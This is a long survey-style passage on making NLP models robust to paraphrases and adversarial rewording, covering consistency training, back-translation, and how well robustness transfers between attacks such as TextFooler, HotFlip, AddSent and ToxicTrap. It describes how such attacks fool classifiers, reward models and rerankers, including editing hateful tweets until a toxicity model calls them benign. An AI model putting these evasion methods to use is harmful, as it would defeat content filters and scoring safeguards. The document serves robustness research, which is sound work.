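Liu and colleagues also collected 240 spoken requests from people who were given a set of intents and slots to express in their own words. Compared with ordinary training, training on all four alterations raised BERT's F1 on these requests from 65.2 to 69.1, an improvement on wording that no generator had produced. Both scores are far below the 93 that BERT reached on ordinary MultiWOZ requests.

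Liu and colleagues sorted BERT's errors by cause. After the training, errors involving varied language fell only from 21 to 20, while those involving speech fell from 14 to 11 and those involving noise from 12 to 10. These counts are small, but they suggest that the training did little to help BERT handle the varied ways people express a request.

### Users' own rephrasings

A deployed assistant can collect rewordings from its users, because people often rephrase a request when it fails. Falke, Boese and colleagues (2020) used a method called MARUPA to turn pairs of failed requests and rewordings into training data for Amazon's assistant (*Leveraging User Paraphrasing Behavior In Dialog Systems To Automatically Collect Annotations*). In one of their examples, the assistant receives "the weekend blind uh lights please" and turns on the lights. The user eventually says "play blinding lights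 by the weekend", and the assistant plays the song.

MARUPA searches for cases where a user's request failed and another request from the same user succeeded shortly afterward. One classifier predicts whether a request failed, using signals such as the assistant's confidence and error codes. Another predicts whether the two requests are paraphrases. This is hard because requests can be almost identical without being paraphrases, such as "set volume to 3" and "set volume to 6", which differ by one character.

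Falke and colleagues therefore trained the paraphrase classifier on pairs that are hard to tell apart. Matching pairs express the same intent and details in different words, while non-matching pairs have similar intents and slots, such as "play blinding lights by the weekend" and "play blinding lights in the kitchen".

MARUPA gives the failed request the same intent as the successful one, but it has to realign the slot labels. For each word in the failed request, it finds the most similarly spelled word in the successful one and copies that word's label. In the example, "blind" matches "blinding" and becomes part of the song title, while "uh" and "please" get no label. MARUPA discards the pair if the average similarity is too low, and it keeps an example only if the same labels recur across many conversations. Falke and colleagues report that retraining on the collected examples can improve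 both intent detection and slot filling.

These rewordings seem ideal for training because they come from users and include requests the assistant got wrong. Leung and Tan (2022), in *Efficient Semi-supervised Consistency Training for Natural Language Understanding*, compared them with back-translation. They trained models to predict the general domain, such as music or shopping, of Portuguese requests to an Amazon assistant. The models learned from 2,998 labelled requests (0.1% of the available labels) and from millions of unlabelled pairs, to which they applied a KL consistency loss much as in UDA.

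Leung and Tan also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The model reads the same request twice with different parts switched off, and the loss penalises differences between the two predictions. This requires no rewording. The table shows accuracy relative to a model trained on all the labels.

| Source of the pairs | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No consistency training | −98.96% |
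| Users' rephrasings | −22.42% |
| Dropout | −12.25% |
| Back-translation | −9.14% |

If the fully trained model were right 90% of the time, these figures would mean accuracies of about 1%, 70%, 79% and 82%. All three kinds of consistency training helped greatly, but users' rephrasings helped least.

Several differences could explain this. There were fewer pairs of rephrasings (2.3 million) than back-translated pairs (3 million). The rephrasings came from failed requests, which aren't typical of what people say to the assistant, while the test set was meant to reflect ordinary use. MARUPA's classifiers may also have paired requests with different meanings, and a consistency loss would then push the model to treat them alike. Leung and Tan didn't test the models on new rephrasings of failed requests, where training on rephrasings would have had the best chance of helping.

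Consistency training also helped only when there were very few labels. With 5% of the labels, the model that used dropout was 2.50% below the fully trained model, while the model trained in the ordinary way was only 1.52% below it.

### Consistency losses for intents and slots

Later work applied a consistency loss to larger language models that write out the intent and slots as text. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on MASSIVE, a collection of voice-assistant requests. Its method, PPCL, adds a Jensen–Shannon term to the usual losses on a request and its paraphrase. A program derives the slot labels for each paraphrase from the annotations of the original request.

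The table shows how much of its performance the model lost when a paraphrase replaced the original request.

| Training | Paraphrases added | Intent accuracy lost | Slot F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests only | 0 | 8.62% | 16.14% |
| Plain augmentation | about 6,000 | 5.92% | 8.89% |
| Plain augmentation | about 50,000 | 3.69% | 4.24% |
| PPCL | about 6,000 | 3.69% | 6.36% |

With the same number of paraphrases, the consistency term clearly helped. For intents, it helped as much as adding roughly eight times as many paraphrases, but for slots, the larger number of paraphrases worked better.

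With synonym substitution, by contrast, the consistency term reduced the loss in slot F1 from 5.13% to 1.44% using about 5,000 rewrites, a better result than plain augmentation with 50,000. The likely reason is that a synonym stays in the same position as the word it replaces, so PPCL can compare the two predictions word by word. For paraphrases, it compares only averages over the whole output, which contain little information about which word has which label.

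The tests that showed these gains used the same kinds of rewriting as the training data. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) gave PPCL a harder test, with new tasks and four Llama and Qwen models, in a comparison much like Sadrieh's. PPCL rarely did better than simply training on varied instructions.

Using only one wording of the instructions in each batch was the most reliable approach for the two smaller models. For the smallest Llama model, this raised the score on the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. Training on varied wordings had already made the models' predictions two to five times closer together on familiar tasks, which left little for a consistency loss to improve. But with every method Sadrieh and Štefánik tried, a gap of as much as 40% to 57% of performance remained between the best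 and worst wordings.

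## Whether robustness carried over to other attacks and rewording styles

A model that trains on back-translations may learn to ignore rewording in general, or only the changes that back-translation tends to make. A researcher can check by training a separate copy of the model on each generator's rewrites, then testing every copy on the rewrites from every generator. The grid below shows invented flip rates for such an experiment, with a row for each model and a column for each test.

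| Training rewrites | Synonym substitution | Back-translation | New sentence structures | Human paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Synonym substitution | 12% | 19% | 39% | 24% |
| Back-translation | 26% | 10% | 37% | 22% |
| New sentence structures | 31% | 18% | 18% | 24% |

The same-generator tests, on the diagonal, have flip rates of 12%, 10% and 18%. These average 13%, compared with 30% for the model that trained on no rewrites, so a researcher who ran only these tests would conclude that training prevented more than half of the flips. In the other six tests of the trained models on machine-written rewrites, the flip rate averages 28%, barely below that 30%. The early tests of SCPN, SEARs and Gan and Ng's paraphraser all used the same generator for training and testing, or closely similar ones.

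Only comparisons within a column isolate the effect of training, because some generators are harder than others. The top row provides the baseline for these comparisons. The model trained on synonyms has a flip rate of 19% on back-translations, barely below the 20% of the model without special training. Its higher flip rate of 39% on new sentence structures is therefore not evidence that robustness transferred to back-translations.

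Researchers who use an attack to generate the test also have to run it again on each trained model, because rewrites that fooled the original model make a much easier test. Yoo and Qi collected film reviews that TextFooler had rewritten to fool an ordinary BERT model. A BERT model trained with their own attack, A2T, classified 94% of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler against the trained model, TextFooler succeeded on 66% of reviews, compared with 85% against the ordinary model.

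Examples that fool one model may not fool another, even if neither has had adversarial training. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, observed this with AddAny, an attack that repeatedly queries a question-answering model to choose words to add to a passage. Words chosen to fool the Match-LSTM model reduced its F1 to 7.6, but another model, BiDAF, scored 57.1 on the same passages. BiDAF scored 4.8 when AddAny targeted it directly.

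### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang also ran a small version of the grid, using added sentences instead of paraphrases. Their attack AddSent changes some words in a question, makes up an answer of the right type, combines the two into a statement, and adds it to the passage. For the question "Where was Chopin born?", it might add "Liszt was born in Chicago." The correct answer stays the same because the new sentence is about somebody else. The model still gets the original question, so this doesn't test paraphrase invariance, but the same problem of transfer arises.

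Training BiDAF on passages with a distracting sentence added raised its F1 on AddSent's test passages from 34.8 to 70.4. Jia and Liang then moved the distracting sentence from the end of the test passages to the start and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. On this version, the same training raised F1 only from 34.3 to 39.2. They concluded that BiDAF had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

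Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, replied that the distracting sentences used in training had been too uniform. To vary them, they put each one at a random place in the passage and took its fake answer from the answers to other questions. The table shows F1 for a stronger version of BiDAF.

| Training | No added sentence | Sentence at end | Sentence at start | Random place | At start, new fake answers |
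|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| Varied sentences | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The model trained on varied sentences did slightly worse than the AddSent model on the AddSent test, but far better on the other three tests.

Most of the original failure came from the position of the added sentence. In a separate comparison, Wang and Bansal varied the fake answers but always put the added sentence in the same place during training. A model trained with it at the start scored 79.8 when the test also put it at the start and 60.2 when the test put it at the end. A model trained with it in the middle scored about 74.5 in both tests, although neither position had appeared in training. Presumably, training had not taught this model to ignore the first or last sentence. Fixed fake answers did less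 damage. With random placement, a model trained on them lost 3.7 points when the test used new ones.

All four of these tests still add an altered version of the question to a passage that contains the answer. Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, trained RoBERTa on similarly varied sentences and tested it on other changes. When they added two distracting sentences, training raised F1 from 45.3 to 76.5. But when they also removed the sentence containing the answer, so that the correct response was "no answer", training lowered F1 from 77.8 to 70.9. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) likewise found adversarial training unreliable, because it largely exploits accidental patterns in the data.

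### From one word-substitution attack to another

Yoo and Qi tested transfer between word-substitution attacks. They trained BERT with A2T, which takes replacement words from word vectors, and with a variant called A2T-MLM, which uses BERT's suggestions. They then ran both of these attacks and four others not used in training on the trained models. Of those four, TextFooler also uses word vectors, BAE uses BERT's suggestions, PWWS uses WordNet, and PSO uses HowNet, another database of word meanings. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on IMDB reviews, so lower is better.

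| Training | A2T | A2T-MLM | TextFooler | BAE | PWWS | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 76.6% | 85.0% | 60.5% | 87.5% | 43.8% |
| A2T | 12.7% | 61.7% | 66.0% | 46.7% | 70.9% | 16.5% |
| A2T-MLM | 34.5% | 48.3% | 88.2% | 52.4% | 87.1% | 29.9% |

A2T training made every attack less successful, including those that take replacement words from other sources. This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than the particular replacements A2T uses. A2T-MLM training transferred less well, and TextFooler succeeded slightly more often after it than before.

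Robustness carried over less well on other datasets. On MR, the set of single sentences from film reviews, A2T training lowered TextFooler's success rate only from 91.6% to 90.6% and PWWS's from 82.1% to 80.4%. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler's success rate rose from 55.9% to 57.9% after A2T training and to 67.7% after A2T-MLM training.

Yoo and Qi repeated these tests with RoBERTa. Across both models, both training attacks and all four datasets, they ran 64 tests against attacks that the models had not trained on. The attack success rate fell in 59 of them, but in 20 of those 59 it fell by less than 5% of its original value. Transfer between word-substitution attacks therefore seems common but often very small.

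Robustness sometimes carried over better when the training and test attacks took their replacement words from the same source. A2T-MLM and BAE both use words suggested by BERT. On SNLI, A2T-MLM training lowered BAE's success rate from 76.7% to 60.9%, while A2T training lowered it only to 75.9%. But some of that gain may not be real. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT's suggestions often change the meaning, in which case a model can appear robust by keeping an answer that is no longer correct. A2T-MLM training also lowered BERT's accuracy on the original SNLI examples from 90.3% to 87.9%.

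In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), Xu, Zhong and colleagues got more erratic results with a recurrent network that classified short Yelp reviews. They attacked it with TextFooler, with two methods that use the classifier's gradients (TYC and HotFlip), and with their own rewriting network, which learns to reproduce a review with changes that fool the classifier. They adjusted each attack to reduce the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to about 75%. They then trained one classifier on stored rewrites from HotFlip, another on stored rewrites from TextFooler, and a third alongside the rewriting network, which kept learning as the classifier changed. The table shows accuracy under attack, so higher is better.

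| Training | TYC | HotFlip | TextFooler | Rewriting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.3% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| HotFlip | 69.5% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 83.2% |
| TextFooler | 73.1% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| Rewriting network | 76.0% | 97.1% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

Training on HotFlip's rewrites made the classifier more vulnerable to three of the four attacks, including HotFlip. Xu and colleagues blame the poor quality of the rewrites, one of which turned "hard to deal with" into "ginko to deal with". Training on TextFooler's rewrites raised accuracy by less than a point against TextFooler but by 12 points against the rewriting network. The classifier trained alongside the rewriting network became almost immune to HotFlip, which was not used in its training, but barely more robust to TYC or TextFooler.

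In this grid, a model's robustness to the attack it was trained on (the diagonal) is a poor guide to its robustness to the other attacks in the row, and can understate or overstate it. Some of the attacks also have little to do with paraphrasing. TYC's rewrites, for example, were mostly gibberish, so it is unclear how a classifier should label them.

Better accuracy on ordinary text doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks either. In *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022) trained BERT classifiers on texts altered in up to 41 ways. Some alterations, such as adding typos or replacing words with synonyms, kept the label. Others changed it in a known way, for example by joining two texts and mixing their labels. With ten original examples per class, training on the altered texts raised accuracy on three sentiment datasets by about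 5% on average but did not make the sentiment classifiers more robust overall. The correlation between accuracy and robustness was −0.28.

The robustness results on Yelp were especially bad. The best label-preserving alterations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 83.9%, but training of this type also raised TextFooler's success rate from 48% to 64%. The success rate of DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, rose from 20% to 41%, even though the label-preserving alterations included random typos. Each success rate comes from only 100 texts, but these increases are too large to be sampling noise alone. On topic classification, by contrast, the label-changing alterations improved both accuracy and robustness.

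### From word changes to new sentence structures

None of these studies trained a model only on synonym substitution and then measured its flip rate on rewrites with a different sentence structure. The LAUG experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest. Training BERT on word changes, speech recognition errors and disfluencies hardly helped it with paraphrased requests, and training it on every type of variation except word changes did not help it with word changes.

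Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on back-translations and tested it against A2T, a word-substitution attack. On IMDB, this lowered the attack's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%, about a third of the improvement from training on A2T itself. The rate fell only from 20.9% to 19.2% on MR and from 25.4% to 24.0% on Yelp. Even the IMDB result is weak evidence of transfer between sentence-level and word-level changes, because back-translation mostly replaces words and keeps the sentence structure.

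Maharana and Bansal trained RoBERTa on distracting sentences alone, then tested it on two kinds of rewording. In one test, SCPN rewrote the question. In the other, a program replaced words with synonyms in the passage sentence that contained the answer. They also trained a model on an equal mixture of all their alterations, including both kinds of rewording. The table shows F1 scores.

| Training | SCPN questions | Synonyms in the passage |
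|---|---|---|
| Original data | 43.7 | 72.0 |
| Distracting sentences | 45.2 | 77.3 |
| All alterations | 60.9 | 76.4 |

Training on distracting sentences improved robustness to synonym substitutions at least as much as training on a mixture that included such substitutions. A model that has learned to check a sentence carefully against the question may cope better with unusual vocabulary. On questions paraphrased by SCPN, however, training on distracting sentences produced less than a tenth of the mixture's improvement.

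The low scores on SCPN's questions may partly reflect bad paraphrases. One of them turned "In what country is Normandy located?" into "Where does Normany exist?", which misspells "Normandy" and no longer asks for a country.

Maharana and Bansal also report a more encouraging result. They used an automatic search to choose how often each alteration, or combination of alterations, appeared in training. One resulting model scored 54.7 on questions rewritten by SCPN, even though the search had set the probability of using SCPN rewrites alone to zero. But the training data may still have included SCPN rewrites combined with distracting sentences, so this may not be a true held-out test.

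*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) tested transfer between simple and complicated sentence structures. BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task called inference. Some examples used the dative alternation, in which "I baked him a cake" can also be written "I baked a cake for him". If some allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land, it follows that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, but not that they have promised to lend Italy itself.

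Before training on such examples, BERT labeled almost every pair a valid inference, probably because the two sentences shared so many words. It was right on 99.9% of valid pairs but only 2.3% of invalid ones. Training on 4,000 examples raised its accuracy on invalid pairs to about 90%, which suggests it had learned the alternation.

Rozen and colleagues then trained separate models on simple sentences, with fewer than 16 words, and complex ones, with more than 25 words and the verb deeper in the parse tree. The model trained on complex sentences did well on both kinds, but the one trained on simple sentences did noticeably worse on complex ones. Changing the main verb made little difference, so for this alternation BERT generalized more easily to new words than to more complex structures.

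A second set of examples, which tested inferences about numbers, showed the opposite pattern. For example, if a marriage lasted more than 7 years, it lasted more than 2 years. After 3,000 training examples, accuracy differed by at most 3.2 percentage points between training on simpler sentences and training on more complex ones. But when all the training numbers lay between 30 and 49, accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299 stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues suspect that BERT had mostly memorized pairs of numbers. A test with the same range of numbers as the training data would have missed this failure, just as a test with familiar sentence structures can miss a failure on paraphrases.

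### From paraphrases to other changes

Some recent studies train on full paraphrases and test on quite different alterations. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, studied reward models, which score a language model's responses. Developers use these scores to train language models or to choose between responses. A reward model should still prefer the better of two responses after any change that affects both equally.

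Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B paraphrase the training responses and added a consistency loss. If r(x, y) is the model's score for response y to prompt x, s is the human score, and y′ is a paraphrase of y, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))², with α = 10.

The reward model was tested on 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases from the same Llama model, typos, extra quotation marks, renamed variables in code, and a misleading passage that the model should ignore. The table shows how often the model preferred the better response, before and after adding the consistency loss, and by how many percentage points the changes lowered its accuracy.

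| Type of prompt | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, altered text | Points lost to paraphrases | Points lost to other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

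The last column makes transfer look stronger than it was, because part of the improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original text. On difficult chat prompts, for example, the gap in accuracy between original and altered text shrank by about 8 points, but more than half of that came from the fall in original accuracy. On safety prompts, the model became less accurate on both kinds of text.

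Accuracy on altered text is a better measure, and it rose by 3 to 4 points on three of the four types of prompt, even though training had included only one of the 28 kinds of change. The consistency loss also beat plain augmentation with the same paraphrases on all four types, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. So the training helped somewhat with other kinds of change, sometimes more than it helped with paraphrases. On reasoning prompts, paraphrasing lowered the model's accuracy slightly more after training than before.

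Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, got worse results from paraphrase training when they tested models with attacks. They studied reward models, retrievers (which find passages relevant to a query) and rerankers (which order those passages). Their paraphrase training penalized a model for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. For comparison, they trained other copies on simple edits to characters and words, on HotFlip's replacements, on perturbed word vectors, or on texts with irrelevant material inserted.

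They then ran four attacks on each model. Three edited an irrelevant passage until the model ranked it first, for up to 512 rounds of edits. The fourth inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeded if the passage's score rose. In the table of results for rerankers, the first three columns give the average number of edits needed (higher is better), and the last gives the fourth attack's success rate (lower is better).

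| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip | Words suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Perturbed word vectors | 168 | 76.2 | 90.9 | 20.1% |
| Inserted material | 112 | 52.4 | 82.5 | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55.4 | 87.5 | 21.1% |

Training on simple edits or HotFlip's replacements made all three editing attacks harder, which agrees with Yoo and Qi's finding that robustness can transfer between word-level attacks. Neither helped against inserted sentences. Paraphrase training made the reranker slightly easier to fool with simple edits and HotFlip, and robustness to these two attacks tended to fall as Tamber and colleagues increased the strength of that training. Paraphrase training also slightly improved the reranker's results on ordinary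 searches, so better performance again came without better robustness.

Paraphrase training barely changed the retrievers' robustness, but it raised the number of edits needed to fool a reward model from 98 to 128 for simple edits and from 94 to 118 for HotFlip. Training on HotFlip's replacements raised these figures to 226 and 258. Tamber and colleagues left paraphrase training out when they combined several training methods because its gains were small and inconsistent.

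This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' results, because their 28 changes were the same for every model, while Tamber and colleagues' editing attacks tried up to 256 candidates in each round and kept those that worked best. Paraphrase training may therefore help with accidental variation in a text but offer little protection against an attacker who searches for the most effective edits. Tamber and colleagues' main tests did not include paraphrases, so they don't measure how well the training worked on paraphrases.

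### From machine to human rewording

There is even less evidence about human paraphrases. None of these studies trained a model on machine-written paraphrases and then measured how much its flip rate changed on paraphrases that people wrote independently. Gan and Ng's handwritten questions come close, but they used the same trick as the training questions.

Training on all four of LAUG's alterations helped BERT with requests that people had spoken in their own words. Paraphrases probably contributed little to this gain, since errors caused by varied language barely decreased.

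Results on machine-written paraphrases are also likely to be too optimistic. Srikanth and colleagues usually found RoBERTa less consistent on human paraphrases than on machine-written ones, even when it had no special training on the machine-written ones. Human paraphrases can themselves differ from what people say spontaneously, as Herzig and Berant found with their semantic parser.

Researchers could use Srikanth and colleagues' 7,782 human paraphrases to test directly whether robustness gained from machine-written paraphrases carries over to human ones. They could train one model on the original problems and another on the same problems plus machine-written paraphrases, then compare the models' accuracy and consistency on the human paraphrases.

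## Why training on one kind of rewording leaves others uncovered

Training on one kind of rewording rarely protects a model against a very different kind, for several possible reasons. The training rewrites may not contain the changes that the new test makes. The model may learn patterns specific to the generator that produced the rewrites instead of learning to handle rewording. Robustness to one kind of change may conflict with robustness to another. Or the model may learn to ignore rewording only for the labels that had plenty of reworded examples. More than one of these could be true. Much of the clearest evidence comes from experiments on spelling and images, which are easier to alter in a controlled way than the wording of a sentence.

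### Changes missing from the training data

If the problem is that the training rewrites lack certain changes, training should help with any new rewrite that makes the same changes as the training rewrites, whoever or whatever wrote it. In the graph argument for consistency training, a missing change corresponds to an edge that is needed for the test but that the generator never produced.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with misspelled words. They trained models to translate French talks into English, using a network that builds a vector for each word from its letters. They altered the French text by scrambling the letters of every word ("noise" → "iones"), by replacing one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noise" → "noide"), or by inserting natural errors from corrections in Wikipedia's edit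 history, which covered about 40% of the words. The table shows BLEU scores, where higher is better.

| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled | Keyboard errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled and keyboard | 39.2 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
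| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each kind of training worked well on its own kind of error and not at all on the other two. Even the model trained to handle both scrambled words and keyboard errors was barely better than the ordinary model on natural errors. The score of 36.0 for training on natural errors may overstate the benefit, because the training and test errors came from the same list.

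The one exception was the model trained on scrambled words, which also scored 39.5 when the test only swapped two neighbouring letters in each word. A model trained on such swaps scored 2.7 on scrambled words. A swap is one way to scramble a word, so the first model's training included similar changes to those in its test, while the second model's training lacked most of the changes in its test.

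Belinkov and Bisk also examined about 40 natural errors in German and found two common kinds that their artificial errors didn't include. About a third came from pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out letters.

If that is why the training failed, adding omissions should help. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained a translation model on text in which about 40% of the words had a random letter deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped with its neighbour. On German text with as many natural errors as possible, the model's BLEU score was 23.3, compared with 12.5 for a model trained on clean text, which recovered half of the score lost to the errors. Leaving deletions out of the training data reduced the score to 15.0, even though the other three kinds of error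 were still included, while leaving out swaps reduced it only to 23.1.

The same training made no clear difference on Reddit posts, which differ from standard text mainly in vocabulary and style. Training on random typos is unlikely to help a model recognise "catho" as short for "catholique".

### Habits of the generator

A generator also adds features to its output that are unrelated to the intended rewording. *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts* (2022) uses the term "translationese" for the features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. A model trained on back-translations might adapt to translationese. If so, it should do better on any translated text, even text that isn't a paraphrase, but no better on text that people wrote directly in the language.

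Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, found this pattern on the sentence-pair inference task. They replaced the English training examples with back-translations through Spanish or Finnish and fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. They also had Spanish speakers write a new test set, which they translated into English. The accuracies in the table are comparable only within a row, because the top row uses a different set of questions.

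| English test text | Original training text | Back-translated via Spanish | Back-translated via Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in English | 92.1% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Translated from Spanish by people | 78.7% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| Translated from Spanish by machine | 79.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Back-translation through Finnish helped with text translated from Spanish, even by professional translators, so the model wasn't just learning the quirks of one translation system. Artetxe and colleagues attribute the effect to translating the two sentences in each pair separately, which leaves them with fewer words in common and teaches the model to rely less on shared words. Training on Finnish back-translations raised accuracy from 64.9% to 80.6% on English examples designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, but lowered it from 72.9% to 56.6% on examples that test knowledge of antonyms.

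Translation systems show a similar pattern. *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2022) reports that training on back-translations improved scores much more when the text to be translated was itself a translation.

Neither experiment measured flip rates. Artetxe and colleagues also left the original sentences out of the training data, so the effect is probably weaker with ordinary data augmentation, which keeps them. Yu and colleagues' gains carried over from one language model's paraphrases to another's, so a generator's habits can't be the full explanation unless the two models share them.

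### Conflicts between kinds of robustness

Some kinds of robustness are incompatible. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for an artificial task with one strong clue and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong clue, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ (at least one half) and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak clues follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η is small.

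With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak clue is almost useless, but the sign of their sum is correct about 98% of the time. Now consider two attacks:

- A spread-out attack can shift every number by up to 2η. This reverses the weak clues but can't turn x₀ from +1 into −1.
- A concentrated attack can change the numbers by a total of 2. This reverses x₀ but hardly affects the sum of the weak clues, which is typically about 200 in size.

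A classifier that uses only x₀ resists the spread-out attack, and one that uses only the weak clues resists the concentrated attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2, so none does better than always answering +1.

Shifting all the weak clues of an example labelled +1 down by 2η gives them a mean of −η and leaves its strong clue equal to +1 with probability p₀. Reversing the strong clue of an example labelled −1 makes that clue +1 with probability p₀ and leaves its weak clues with a mean of −η. The two altered examples have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any classifier that does well on one must do badly on the other.

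For text, this would require a single sentence to be a rewrite of both a positive and a negative review, which can't happen if all the rewrites preserve the label. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that robustness to synonyms rules out robustness to new sentence structures. But faulty generators could create a conflict, for example by turning both "an excellent film" and "a mediocre film" into "a decent film".

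A milder conflict is still possible, because a model may not have the capacity or the training data to become equally robust to everything. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. Separate models, each trained on one attack, classified 71.0% of the photographs correctly under a spread-out attack and 66.2% under a concentrated one. A single model could therefore be expected to reach at most 66.2% when the attacker chose the worse attack for each photograph. The best model trained on both attacks reached 61.1%, about 5 points below that limit, while the model trained only on the spread-out attack reached 16.4%.

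An image model trained on both pixel changes and rotations scored 65.7% when the attacker could use only one of them, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. Similarly, training a text classifier on synonym substitution and reordering separately may not prepare it for a sentence with both.

Belinkov and Bisk's results also suggest a modest conflict. Their model trained on all three kinds of error scored 3 to 4 points lower on each kind than the model trained only on that kind. But each kind appeared in only a third of the first model's training sentences, so the gap may just reflect fewer examples. A stronger sign of conflict is that training on scrambled words lowered the score on keyboard errors from 8.3 to 3.1. The network had learned to weight letters in different positions nearly equally, which helps when their order is random but otherwise discards information.

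### Labels with few reworded examples

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, studied whether a network that learns to ignore a change in one class of images also ignores it in another. They used pictures of 49 handwritten Japanese characters and rotated each by a random angle. The most common character had 4,828 training pictures and the rarest had 5. They measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions for a test picture and for newly rotated versions of it.

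The rarer the character, the more the predictions changed, even though rotation works the same way for every character. Showing the rare pictures more often helped only partly. The pattern also remained when every class had the same number of original pictures but the larger classes had more altered versions of them. The variety of alterations within a class therefore seems to matter more than the number of originals. Zhou and colleagues leave open why networks behave this way.

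An image generator that learned the dataset's variations without seeing the labels reduced the problem. Using it to alter pictures of rare characters raised average accuracy across the classes from 42.2% to 50.0% when the backgrounds varied. It gave no improvement on a much larger image collection covering 8,142 species.

If paraphrases work the same way, a model should have a higher flip rate on labels with few training rewrites, even when the same generator wrote the training and test paraphrases. This could matter for voice assistants, where some intents are rare. Okur and colleagues created such an imbalance by not paraphrasing five intents with short utterances, but they didn't test on paraphrases. A shortage of rewrites for some labels is a poor explanation for failures in sentiment classification, where both labels usually have many rewrites and the model still fails on new sentence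 structures.

### Training on several attacks

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of changes. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, did this with a BERT model that classifies tweets as benign, offensive or hateful. Their attack, ToxicTrap, edits offensive and hateful tweets until the model calls them benign. It misspells words, replaces letters with lookalike characters and substitutes synonyms. They trained one model on ToxicTrap's rewrites and another on rewrites from five older attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, A2T, DeepWordBug and TextBugger.

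| Training | ToxicTrap's success rate | F1 on ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 0.730 |
| ToxicTrap | 11.2% | 0.738 |
| Five other attacks | 6.1% | 0.685 |

Training on the other five attacks protected the model against ToxicTrap better than training on ToxicTrap itself. But one of the five, TextBugger, makes the same kinds of misspelling as ToxicTrap and takes its synonyms from the same word vectors, so the model had largely seen ToxicTrap's kinds of change in training. The result fits the idea that coverage matters, but doesn't show that the model can handle a kind of change it has never seen. The five attacks probably also supplied more training rewrites in total than ToxicTrap alone.

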